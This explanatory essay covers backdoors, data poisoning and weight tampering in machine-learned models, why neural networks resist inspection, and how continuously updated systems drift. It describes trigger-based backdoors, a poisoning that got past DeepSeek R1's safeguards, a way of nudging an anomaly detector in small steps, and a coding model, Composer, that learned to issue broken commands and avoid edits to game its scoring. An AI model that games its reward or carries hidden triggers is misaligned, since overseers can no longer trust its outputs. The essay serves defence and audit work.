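# Hidden tampering in machine-learned models: why trained weights are hard to inspect, how they are compromised, and how compromise is detected

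## What a learned model is and what it means to compromise one

A machine-learned model, such as a spam filter or a chatbot, is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers set by a training procedure rather than rules written by a programmer. Hidden tampering means deliberately changing such a program, in a way its users are unlikely to notice, so that it does something they do not expect. The subject is part of computer security and shares much of its vocabulary. A large model is harder to inspect than ordinary code, which an engineer can read line by line, because it consists of billions of numbers with no notes explaining them.

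### Weights, training and fine-tuning

Those numbers are the model's weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on openly published AI models, calls them "the fundamental numerical parameters that define a model's behaviour". In a neural network, the design behind most current AI, the weights sit on the connections between small processing units called neurons, which are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by the weight of the connection, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function to the total and passes the outcome to the next layer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that in an image model, the first layers may come to detect edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. The network learns these features during training, without a programmer choosing them.

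Training usually begins with random weights. The procedure runs a batch of examples through the network and computes a single number, called the loss, that measures how wrong the outputs are. For each weight, it then works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, each weight w becomes w − η · ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight, and η is a small step size. The procedure repeats this with batch after batch, and for the largest models it runs for weeks or months, over billions or trillions of examples. Each weight is therefore its starting value plus a very large number of small adjustments from unrelated examples, and the stored file does not record what each example contributed.

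Developers call this long first stage pre-training. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data, such as radiological images for a model that a hospital will use. Because adjusting every weight of a large model is expensive, many developers leave the original weights unchanged and train an adapter, which is a small set of added weights that changes the model's behaviour. One common kind adds the product of two thin tables of numbers to a table of the model's weights. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the thin tables might be 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, so training sets about 65,500 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The developer can share the adapter as a separate small file.

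The model from which fine-tuning starts is called the base model. If the inspector trusts its source, they can compare its weights with the fine-tuned weights to see which ones changed.

Different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build applications on it, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a classification of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST. A hospital's chatbot might depend on web pages written by thousands of strangers, a base model from one company and an adapter from another. Someone could tamper with the data or the model each time it is handed over.

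### Compromise, backdoor, trigger and payload

A compromise is a deliberate change to a model, made by someone without the right to make it, that alters what the model does. The definition is based on the idea of integrity, which *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications". The attacker can also be the model's own supplier. A company that trains a model has the right to set its weights, but it has no right to give a customer a model with harmful behaviour that it conceals from that customer, so doing that is also a compromise.

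Suppose a school uses a chatbot that answers questions about capital cities. When a pupil asks for the capital of Australia, it answers Canberra, and when a pupil suggests Sydney, it corrects the mistake. It does equally well for every other country. But if the question contains the phrase "as my old atlas has it", the chatbot agrees with whatever capital the pupil guesses, even if the guess is Sydney.

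This kind of hidden behaviour, which appears only when the input contains a particular feature, is called a backdoor, or a "trojan" by some researchers. The phrase about the atlas is the trigger, the feature that activates the backdoor, and agreement with the wrong guess is the payload, the behaviour that results. If an examiner gives the chatbot 200 wrong guesses that include the phrase and it agrees with 190 of them, the attack success rate is 95 per cent.

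*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes the pattern more formally. The attacker wants a model with compromised weights θ′ to perform as well as one with clean weights θ on an ordinary input x, and to produce the payload on x ⊕ t, the same input with the trigger t added. The study separates injection, when the attacker causes the change from θ to θ′, from activation, when the triggered input arrives. The attacker need not be present for activation. For example, Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding assistant that inserts exploitable bugs whenever the code follows American comment conventions or uses naming styles peculiar to US federal contractors. The victims would activate the backdoor themselves during ordinary work.

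An attacker can produce θ′ through the training data or by changing the stored weights. Poisoning means compromising a model through its training data. The attacker gets examples into the training set that pair the atlas phrase with agreement, and the developer's own training procedure then produces θ′. Weight tampering means changing the stored weights directly, without using training data. The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Vassilev and colleagues classify direct changes to a model as "model poisoning", while *On the Privacy of LLMs* uses the term "weight poisoning".

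An attacker can compromise a model without a backdoor, for example by poisoning the chatbot so that it always gets African capitals wrong. Banerjee and Aarne call this kind of deliberate degradation sabotage, and they think ordinary performance checks will catch it fairly easily. They worry more about backdoors, which can stay dormant through such checks, and in the long run about what they call secret loyalties, where a model schemes on an attacker's behalf across many situations without a trigger.

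### Errors, theft and adversarial inputs

An accidental error does not mean that a model has been compromised. If the chatbot gives Almaty as the capital of Kazakhstan because much of its training text dates from before the government moved in 1997, it is wrong, but no attacker made it so. Vassilev and colleagues leave such flaws out of their classification, but an inspector may struggle to tell them from tampering. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, that false alarms were a major problem throughout their work, often because a detector had picked up a network's ordinary misclassifications. Even a better detector could not measure intent from the weights, so an inspector can at best find behaviour that looks designed.

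Stealing a model's weights is a breach of confidentiality, whereas compromising the model is a breach of integrity. A thief who copies the chatbot's file doesn't change its answers. Theft requires only permission to read the file, while weight tampering requires permission to write to it. Some thieves don't need access to the file. In what Vassilev and colleagues call model extraction, the attacker sends a model many queries and uses the replies to work out its weights or build a similar model. Theft can still aid compromise, because an attacker who knows the weights can plan a stronger attack.

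An adversarial input is crafted to make an unaltered model go wrong. Nicolas Papernot, then at Google Brain, explained the method at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019). The attacker calculates how the loss changes with each part of the input (∂L/∂x) and adjusts the input, much as training uses the change in loss with each weight (∂L/∂w) to adjust the weights. At the same workshop, Bo Li of the University of Illinois showed a stop sign with black and white rectangles stuck to it, which a vision system misread as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign until the car was very close.

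An adversarial input closely resembles a backdoor from the outside. Reese and colleagues concede that when a patch on an image reliably produces a wrong answer, the patch could be either an adversarial input or a backdoor's trigger. An attacker trains or writes a backdoor into the weights, but finds an adversarial input afterwards, for a model whose weights nobody has tampered with. Replacing the model with a trusted copy therefore removes a backdoor but leaves an adversarial input as effective as before.

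### Who attacks, who inspects, and with what access

The attacker with the least access is a data contributor, someone whose writing ends up in the training set. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) covers both people who can alter web text that developers later collect and outside contractors who supply fine-tuning data. Someone who plants text on the web never touches the model and cannot be sure the text will pass the developer's filters.

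A supplier has full access to the model before anyone else sees it. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) assumes an attacker who publishes a backdoored model after checking that the trigger works and that the model performs ordinary tasks well enough for people to want it. After release, this attacker cannot control what downloaders do with the model. A bank that buys its loan-approval model from an outside firm faces the same danger. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues use this scenario in their work on undetectable backdoors.

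Insiders have legitimate access to the data, the training code or the weights. Banerjee and Aarne name executives as well as engineers, since senior people can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. Reese and colleagues mention news reports that an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance sabotaged model training by manipulating code.

Intruders must first gain access to the model. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) assumes an attacker who can read and write the model file, for example by hijacking a publishing account or intercepting the file before it reaches the user. This attacker does not need the victim's private training data and cannot observe the model in use. A state intelligence service could work through any of these attackers. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers and expect few attacks from ordinary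 criminals, because ransomware and theft pay better.

It is hard to establish how often models are compromised. Reese and colleagues describe most of the publicly known cases as academic demonstrations or fairly simple attempts, and when they ran detectors on models from public repositories, they found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. That is somewhat reassuring, but the finding is only as reliable as the detectors. However, Banerjee and Aarne cite a 2025 case in which a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, acting alone and without inside access, placed text in public code repositories. The text entered the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and users could then get past the model's safeguards.

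What an inspector can find also depends on access. An inspector with black-box access can only send inputs and look at outputs, while one with white-box access can also see the weights. (Vassilev and colleagues, who define the terms for attackers, reserve "white-box" for full knowledge, including the training data, and call anything in between "gray-box".) *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts defences by stage. Before training, the defender can remove suspicious examples from the data; during training, limit the effect of bad ones; and afterwards, use the weights and a small set of clean examples. The developer is best placed because it can act at all three stages, whereas a buyer comes in only at the last. Reese and colleagues took the buyer's position as their standard case, because organisations that get models from vendors or public repositories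 often have little or no view of the training data.

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes the inspector in the worst position, someone who has downloaded a model but can only converse with it, knows nothing about the trigger, and has no original weights for comparison. This is somewhat too pessimistic for a downloader, who has the downloaded model's weights on disk, but it fits a customer who uses a company's model over the internet.

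### The argument in five premises

If reading and testing both fail to reveal a compromise, nobody can establish that a model is sound by examining the model alone. Step by step, the argument is this:

1. An inspector can check an explicit statistical model by reading it. A regression, for example, is a formula with one coefficient for each factor, and a person who knows the subject can see whether a coefficient makes sense.
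2. An inspector cannot check a trained neural network that way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the inner workings of models as "poorly understood".
3. So a malicious change can sit in a network where reading does not show it. Banerjee and Aarne draw the contrast with ordinary software, where security tools can flag a modification to the code, while poisoned data can leave "no obvious fingerprints in the final system".
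4. Testing the network on sampled inputs does not show the change either. Backdoors, as Reese and colleagues put it, "remain dormant during normal testing".
5. So trust must rest on provenance (a verifiable record of where a model came from and who did what to it), on protection of the data and the weights, and on monitoring of the model in use.

Simple arithmetic supports the fourth premise. If a share p of all questions contains the trigger, the probability that none of n randomly drawn test questions contains it is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the atlas phrase appears in one question in ten million, an examiner who draws 10,000 questions will miss it 99.9 per cent of the time and may well give the chatbot full marks. The attacker also controls p by choosing the phrase. Papernot made the general point at the National Academies workshop that accuracy tests measure a model's average performance, while security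 often depends on the worst case.

The conclusion depends on both the third and fourth premises, since either a reliable way of reading networks or a reliable test would be enough to block it. It also depends on there being no other way to inspect a model. Someone might search for the trigger instead of waiting for a random sample to contain it, or look for statistical anomalies in the weights without knowing what the weights mean. Reese and colleagues recommend provenance checks and continuous monitoring alongside rigorous testing before deployment, which is a weaker position than the fifth premise.

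## Why a regression can be read and a neural network cannot

According to the first two premises, a regression is readable but a neural network is not. Both are lists of numbers that a training procedure has fitted to data, so the difference must lie in what a single number means and what an inspector can compare it with.

### A credit model with three numbers

Suppose a lender predicts whether applicants will repay a loan from their annual income and the number of payments they have missed in the past. The lender uses logistic regression, a common choice in this trade. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that the American credit-scoring company FICO trains its models this way and gives interpretability as a reason. The model computes the log-odds of repayment, which is the natural logarithm of the probability of repayment divided by the probability of default:

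log-odds of repayment = −1.0 + 0.04 × income in thousands − 0.9 × missed payments

An applicant with an income of 50,000 and two missed payments gets log-odds of −1.0 + 2.0 − 1.8 = −0.8. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)) converts this to a probability of 0.31. If the lender approves only applicants above 0.5, this applicant gets no loan.

Now someone with write access to the model file changes −0.9 to −0.1. The same applicant's score becomes −1.0 + 2.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, which corresponds to a probability of 0.69, and the lender approves the loan. The model has only three numbers, so anyone who prints them can see the change.

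| Term | Original | Altered | Effect on the odds of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −1.0 | −1.0 | Sets the odds at 0.37 for someone with no income and no missed payments |
| Income, per thousand | 0.04 | 0.04 | Each extra thousand multiplies the odds by 1.04 |
| Missed payments | −0.9 | −0.1 | Each missed payment multiplies the odds by 0.41 in the original and by 0.90 after the change |

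The auditor can also say what the change does. One missed payment counts as much as 22,500 of lost income in the original model (0.9 ÷ 0.04), but only as much as 2,500 in the altered one. A loan officer with no training in statistics could tell the auditor that the second figure is far too low.

### What else an auditor can check

The quickest check is the sign of each coefficient. More missed payments should lower the chance of repayment, so a positive coefficient would need explaining. But an odd sign does not prove tampering. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The records did show this pattern, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively, and nobody had interfered with the data.

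A coefficient can also be wrong even when its sign is right and its size is believable. If the attacker had changed −0.9 to −0.7, few loan officers would object. The standard error, which estimates how much a coefficient would vary across different samples of past loans, can help an auditor detect such a change. If the standard error for missed payments is 0.05, the data support values between about −1.0 and −0.8, and −0.7 lies four standard errors from the fitted value. The auditor has to calculate the standard error from the data, because an attacker who can change a coefficient can also change the stored standard error.

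To look for influential data points, the auditor leaves out a row or a group of rows, refits the model and measures how far the coefficients move. In a file of several thousand loans, a few dozen rows that pull the missed-payments coefficient sharply towards zero are worth examining. To catch tampering by insiders, O'Reilly's *Proposals for model vulnerability and security*, an article for practitioners, also recommends running the model on the company's own employees, consultants and contractors and looking for unusually favourable predictions.

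The most powerful check is to refit the model. The loss of a logistic regression is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, as long as no input duplicates the others and no combination of inputs perfectly separates repayers from defaulters. Anyone who refits the model on the same data therefore gets −0.9 again, wherever the search starts. If the stored file contains −0.1, it does not match the data. Refitting exposes weight tampering but not poisoning, because poisoned data produces the same poisoned coefficient each time.

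An attacker can also leave the coefficients alone and put a backdoor in the ordinary code around the model. O'Reilly describes an insider who edits this code to return a favourable decision for an impossible applicant, aged 0 with 99 years at the same address. An auditor who reads only the table of coefficients will miss the backdoor, but one who reads the program may find it.

### What fails in a network

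Replace the formula with a small neural network that takes the same two inputs and has ten hidden units, which are neurons between the inputs and the output. Hidden unit j computes

hⱼ = max(0, aⱼ × income + bⱼ × missed payments + cⱼ)

and the network adds up the results:

log-odds of repayment = d + v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + v₁₀h₁₀

This network has 41 numbers: 20 weights on the inputs, 10 constants inside the units, 10 output weights and one final constant. Suppose b₄, the weight from missed payments to unit 4, is 2.1. The auditor cannot tell from that number alone whether a missed payment helps or hurts the applicant. It hurts through unit 4 if the output weight v₄ is negative and helps if v₄ is positive. If unit 4 outputs zero for this applicant, a small change in missed payments has no effect through it.

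The log-odds change with missed payments at a rate equal to the sum of vⱼbⱼ over the units that are above zero. Different units are above zero at different incomes, so no single number in the file gives the effect of missed payments, as −0.9 did in the regression. An attacker who changes b₄ alters the result only for applicants for whom unit 4 is above zero, and there may be few of them. The same flexibility means that a network nobody has tampered with can learn that missed payments matter less for some groups, such as people with very high incomes.

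In larger networks, individual units are also hard to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, explains that single neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to people, rather than to one concept such as "blue". Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a pattern of activity across many of them. For example, two neurons can represent three features as three directions 120 degrees apart, if the features seldom occur together. One neuron can then take part in all three features and the other in two, so neither neuron represents a single feature by itself.

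Refitting fails too, because many different sets of weights compute the same function. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every output unchanged, so ten units can be arranged in 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 equivalent ways. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and constant by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, such as doubling the former and halving the latter, can also preserve every output, which gives infinitely many more variants.

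These variants behave identically, but training can also produce networks that behave differently. The statistician Leo Breiman reports in *Statistical Modeling* (2001) that he trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data with three inputs, changing only the random starting weights. He got 32 distinct solutions with about the same error on test data. An auditor who retrains a suspect network and gets different weights has therefore learned almost nothing, because retraining would probably change the weights of an untampered network too.

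An auditor can find which weights changed by comparing the model with a trusted copy, as easily in a neural network as in a regression. In the credit model, the auditor could also express the change as an equivalent amount of income, but in a large network they would still have to work out what the change does.

### Whether to accept opacity

Breiman thought statisticians should accept models they could not read if those models predicted better. He divided statisticians into two cultures. The data modelling culture, which he estimated included 98 per cent of them, assumes that the data come from a process of a known form, such as a linear equation plus random noise. Its members estimate the coefficients and check the fit with statistical tests. Members of the algorithmic modelling culture treat the process as unknown and judge any procedure by how accurately it predicts new data. Neural networks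 belong to this culture.

His grades for two methods show the trade-off between interpretability and prediction. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, got an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. A random forest, in which many such trees vote, got an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. On a data set of letters of the alphabet, the forest had an error rate of 3.4 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for a single tree.

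Breiman also warned that when someone fits a regression and interprets its coefficients, the conclusions are "about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism". This is a serious problem for a scientist, but it matters less to someone inspecting a model for tampering, because the model's mechanism is what they want to understand.

His criticism of the usual checks is a bigger problem for the auditor. He simulated a regression problem with seven inputs and a controlled amount of curvature, and standard tests did not reject a straight-line model until the curvature was extreme. He also reported that William Cleveland, a founder of residual analysis, admitted that the method could not reveal a poor fit in more than four or five dimensions. A real credit model has many more inputs, so clean-looking residuals are weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

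In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity in algorithms. Companies and governments may keep an algorithm secret on purpose. People may lack the technical training to understand it. The algorithm may also work at a scale, and in a way, that does not match human reasoning, so that even an expert with the complete code and data struggles to follow it.

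The credit model can be opaque in either of the first two ways. The lender may refuse to publish its coefficients, or a customer who sees them may not know what log-odds are. Disclosure would solve the first problem, and a competent auditor could solve the second. Neither would solve a mismatch with human reasoning, the kind of opacity that the second premise describes. An inspector of a commercial chatbot usually faces secrecy as well as this mismatch, and should not confuse the two.

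The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects Breiman's bargain for decisions that seriously affect people's lives. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that people making such decisions should use models that are interpretable from the start. She means models whose form is deliberately restricted, for example to a few rules, or to a score that can only rise as a given input rises. The right restriction depends on the field, so she offers no general definition.

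Cynthia Rudin's best-known comparison involves COMPAS, a proprietary tool that uses more than 130 factors and that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules did about as well. The simpler model predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. If someone changed "more than three" to "more than thirty", anyone reading the rules could see the change.

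Rudin calls the conflict between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms on a fixed data set varied by at most 1 per cent. Interpretable results helped her team find mistakes in the data, and fixing those improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm would have.

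She is equally critical of the common practice of keeping a black box and supplying a second, simpler model to explain it. An explanation that matched the original perfectly would make the original unnecessary, and one that matches 90 per cent of the time is wrong in the other 10 per cent. This is a severe problem for someone looking for a backdoor, because a backdoor affects very few inputs. An explanation could agree with the compromised model on 99.99 per cent of ordinary cases and still leave out the payload.

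Rudin admits that interpretable models can take a lot of work, because they need experts in the field and finding the best small set of rules is a hard computational problem. She also observes that companies can make money more easily from a secret model than from three published rules. Her case is strong for the credit example, where the inputs are few and meaningful and a lender could decline to buy a black box. It is much less useful to someone who needs a chatbot, because nobody has found a short list of rules that can hold a conversation.

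### Regressions that are hard to read

Lipton disputes that linear models are inherently interpretable. He distinguishes three senses in which a model can be transparent: a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time; each part, such as an input or a coefficient, has an intuitive meaning; or the training procedure is well understood, with a proof that it reaches a unique answer.

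The three-number credit model passes all of these tests. A regression with 50,000 inputs, one for each word in an email, fails the first, and Lipton points out that a compact neural network could be easier to work through. A regression whose inputs are anonymous or heavily processed fails the second. Even when the inputs are familiar, the meaning of a coefficient depends on which other inputs the model includes. The association between flu risk and vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

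Correlated inputs cause particular trouble. Suppose the lender adds annual spending in thousands, and most applicants spend about as much as they earn. Then these two formulas give nearly the same results for most people:

0.04 × income + 0 × spending

0.54 × income − 0.50 × spending

When income and spending are both 50, both formulas give 2.0. If the applicant reports spending of 40 instead, the first formula still gives 2.0, but the second gives 7.0. For someone with two missed payments, this raises the probability of repayment from 0.31 to 0.985. Someone who substituted the second formula would have put something very like a backdoor into a linear model, with low reported spending as the trigger. The signs of both coefficients look sensible, since lenders like high income and dislike high spending. The standard errors are less useful as a warning than before, because data in which two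 inputs move together contain little information about their separate effects. Refitting would still expose the change, unless the two columns were identical and the fit had no unique answer.

Breiman found a similar problem in choosing which variables to include. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables from 30, and many of the resulting regressions usually fit almost equally well. He gives an example of three equations whose errors are within 1 per cent of each other. The eighth variable has a coefficient of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another, and does not appear in the third. A dishonest supplier could pick whichever of these models favoured its friends and defend the choice by citing the model's accuracy. An auditor could read the chosen model without discovering why the supplier chose it.

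### Poisoning a regression that stays legible

An attacker can also compromise a regression through its training data without making it harder to read. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) was the first systematic study of poisoning attacks on linear regression. In these attacks, the attacker adds rows to the training data, keeping each value within the normal range, to make the trained model's error as large as possible.

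They tested the attack on three public data sets, covering house prices, interest rates on Lending Club loans, and doses of the blood thinner warfarin. When poisoned rows made up 20 per cent of the warfarin data, the attack changed the predicted dose by about 139 per cent for half of the patients and by about 359 per cent for a tenth of them. When poisoned rows made up 8 per cent, the change for half of the patients was about 75 per cent.

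The poisoned warfarin model is an ordinary linear formula, and a pharmacist could read each coefficient, but it had 167 inputs after Jagielski and colleagues converted categories into separate columns. They judged their attacks by prediction error, which leaves open whether a pharmacist would have noticed anything odd in the coefficients. Large errors across all patients should show up in tests on clean data. The researchers note that an attacker could use the same methods to cause errors only in selected cases, which would be harder to catch, but they did not test this.

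In the credit example, poisoning would defeat several of the auditor's checks at once. The attacker would add records of people who missed payments and then repaid, to move the missed-payments coefficient to −0.1. Refitting the model would give −0.1 again, and the standard error would not reveal the tampering because it is calculated from the same data. The auditor would have to recognize that −0.1 is implausible or examine the rows that produced it.

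The simplicity of regression helps the defender here. Jagielski and colleagues propose a defence called TRIM, which fits the model, sets aside the rows it predicts worst, fits again on the rest and repeats until the result settles. In most of their experiments, the error stayed within 1 per cent of that of a model trained on clean data. They also prove a limit on the error of the best possible solution to the trimming problem. If α is the number of poisoned rows divided by the number of clean ones, there is a subset containing a share 1 − α of the clean rows on which that error is at most 1 + α/(1 − α) times the clean model's training loss. For α = 0.2, that factor is 1.25. TRIM may not find the best solution, so the proof does not fully cover TRIM itself.

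Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, later tested another defence on 26 data sets and found it effective against the attacks they considered. They stress that regression models help to control power supplies and physical machinery as well as drug doses. Such a defence works by improving the data and the fit, and being able to read the finished formula helps only a little.

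### What interpretability research can recover

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal calculations produce its behaviour, challenges the second premise. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activity in one layer as a sum of a few learned features. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to a single concept, even where the neurons do not. They can switch a feature off and see what changes.

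These methods do recover part of what a network computes. Barez and colleagues describe progress in extracting features, tracing the groups of components behind particular tasks, and changing behaviour by intervening on them. Their survey also includes figures that show the limits of these methods. Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues replaced one type of component throughout an 18-layer language model with a more readable substitute. The altered model's top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the test prompts, even though the researchers left unchanged the attention layers, which move information between words. Preparing such substitutes for a model with nine billion weights took roughly 3,800 hours of computing on advanced chips.

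Like the weights, the features are not unique. When researchers retrain a sparse autoencoder on the same data with different random choices, often fewer than half of the features reappear, although broad groups of features are more stable.

An experiment from November 2026 shows how a better account of a network's parts can still fail to explain its behaviour. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) studied Pythia-70M, a small language model built for research. The sparse autoencoders he used describe the activity at each word with at most 16 features from a list of 32,768. In the two layers he examined most closely, they leave 12.5 and 14.8 per cent of the variation unexplained. Li switched off one feature at a time and tried to predict how the features in the next layer would respond.

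In 84 per cent of cases, switching off one feature changed which features the next layer used. The standard method assumes that the same features stay in use. Li's method recalculates which features are used, and this reduced the typical error from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is the error from predicting no change. But the improved predictions did worse than the standard method's when he used them to forecast the model's output in a test of subject-verb agreement.

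The hardest part of inspecting a network is showing that something is absent. Barez and colleagues warn that a readable substitute for a network may produce the same outputs by different means, so finding no suspicious mechanism in the substitute does not rule one out in the original. They recommend that researchers state how much of a model they examined and limit their claims to that part. An inspector may not need a complete explanation to find a backdoor, and some detectors look only for statistical traces in the weights. Developers could train networks to be easier to interpret, much as Rudin proposes for simpler models, but Barez and colleagues say that deployed systems still use conventional designs.

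### How far the contrast goes

Much of the contrast is one of degree. Nobody can keep a regression with 50,000 coefficients in mind, and an auditor could check the 41-number credit network quite thoroughly without reading its weights. The network has only two inputs, so the auditor could chart its prediction for every realistic combination of income and missed payments and see any odd region. This becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows, because 20 inputs with only ten values each already give 10²⁰ combinations.

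Two differences are closer to differences of kind, and they hold even for the ten-unit network, so they do not come from size alone. First, a regression coefficient has the same effect on the log-odds whatever the applicant's other inputs are, while the effect of a network weight depends on the rest of the network and on the input. Second, a well-posed regression has one correct set of coefficients for a given set of data, which the auditor can compare with the file, but a network has no single correct set of weights to use for this comparison.

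Reading a small regression with meaningful inputs is a good way to detect altered coefficients but a poor way to detect poisoned data. Inspectors in 2026 cannot read a large neural network this way. This limit is not a mathematical law, and better interpretability methods could weaken it.

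## Systems that go on learning from use

The auditor of the credit model could compare its stored file with a trusted copy, or refit the model and check that the numbers matched. The result of either check applies to later loan applicants only if the file stays the same. In many systems the file changes, because the operator keeps training the model on data from its use.

### How a system changes after release

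A frozen model keeps the same weights until someone replaces it. Most language models work this way, and *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the usual model as "a static artifact" that gains nothing from the tasks it performs. Its answers still vary with the conversation, but two inspectors with the same file are examining the same model.

With periodic retraining, the operator gathers new data, trains a new version and replaces the old one. A company might retrain a spam filter every week. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, in about a year, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Each version does not change while it is in use, so an auditor can at least examine the versions one at a time.

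With continuous updating, the model changes as inputs arrive. Simple detectors can adjust their numbers after every input, which computer scientists call online learning. Large networks need bigger batches, but the gap between versions can still be short. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor, a code-editor company, trains its coding model Composer on its users' sessions. Cursor releases new weights as often as every five hours.

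Operators can train a model on user feedback on any schedule. OpenAI has trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and Cursor infers approval from how programmers respond to the model's work. In both cases, strangers supply part of the training signal used to change the weights.

A system can also change its behaviour while its weights stay the same. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave a model with fixed weights a store of written notes and tested it as an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, on 97 simulated banking requests. After each attempt the agent wrote a rule of the form "when this happens, do that", which it could look up later. Its success rate rose to 1.6 times the rate without notes when it was told only whether it had succeeded, and to 2.6 times when it was also shown the correct solution after a failure. The researchers work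 for a company that sells the memory system, though they have published their data.

An auditor who compared this agent's weights with a trusted copy would find that they matched and miss the entire change. The notes are in plain language, so the auditor can read them. They also transfer easily between models. The success rate of the open-weight model Mistral Large rose by 22 percentage points when it used notes written by an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5. A false note could presumably spread the same way, but Tablan and colleagues did not test that.

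### The audited version and the version in use

If an audit takes two weeks and the operator releases new weights every five hours, the operator may have released 67 newer versions by the time the auditor reports, and the findings then apply to a model that nobody is using. Auditing every release would solve this, but Tablan and colleagues list repeating evaluation and safety checks among the burdens that deter many organisations from updating weights.

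Continuous updating also makes it harder to determine what the weights should be, because an auditor refitting the model needs the starting weights and every input in the order it arrived.

The system's own outputs also shape the data it learns from next. A lender sees repayment records only for the people it lends to. If someone tampers with the credit model so that it rejects applicants from one town, the lender will get no new repayment records from that town, so retraining will not correct the model.

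Cursor found two such loops in Composer. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so those failures never counted against the model, and it learned to issue deliberately broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. Later, the model began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the scoring did not penalise code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues noticed through monitoring that the model was making fewer edits, and changed the scoring. Neither case involved an attacker, but an auditor who found a model breaking its own commands on hard tasks might reasonably have suspected one.

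Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, measured what such a loop does over longer periods. He had a small language model shop in a simulated online store by day, and each night he trained an adapter on the attempts that had been judged successful. He tested every version on the same 50 tasks, which were never used for training. When attempts were judged by the true outcome of each purchase, the average score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and held there. When the model judged its own attempts, the score reached 55 by day 7 and fell to 27 by day 14.

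He then tried a separate judge that read the customers' reactions. Three of five runs collapsed to almost zero after the first night because the judge had counted polite thanks as success. Each of the three had learned from only one to three failures mislabelled in this way, and nobody had planted them. The models were very small and their task was narrow, and most of what they learned or lost was the habit of completing a purchase.

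### Moving a detector in small steps

An attacker can exploit this kind of learning without sending anything that the system would reject. Suppose a security program records how many megabytes an office computer uploads each hour. It keeps a running mean m, rejects any reading more than d above m, and uses each accepted reading x to update the mean:

m becomes (1 − a)m + ax

Let the mean m start at 100, with d = 10 and a = 0.05. An attacker who controls the computer sends a reading exactly at the limit, so x = m + d. The new mean is (1 − a)m + a(m + d) = m + ad, which is 0.5 higher. The limit also rises by 0.5, so the attacker's next reading can be 0.5 larger.

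| Readings sent | Mean | Limit | Change from previous version | Change from original version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 110 | – | – |
| 1 | 100.5 | 110.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 105 | 115 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 20 | 110 | 120 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 40 | 120 | 130 | 0.5 | 20 |

After 30 steps the detector accepts a reading of 125, which it would have rejected at the start. Every reading it accepted satisfied the rule in force at the time.

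Comparing each version with the previous one cannot expose this attack. No accepted reading can raise the mean by more than ad, so an alarm set to detect increases above 0.5 never sounds. A slightly lower threshold causes false alarms whenever a genuine reading falls near the limit.

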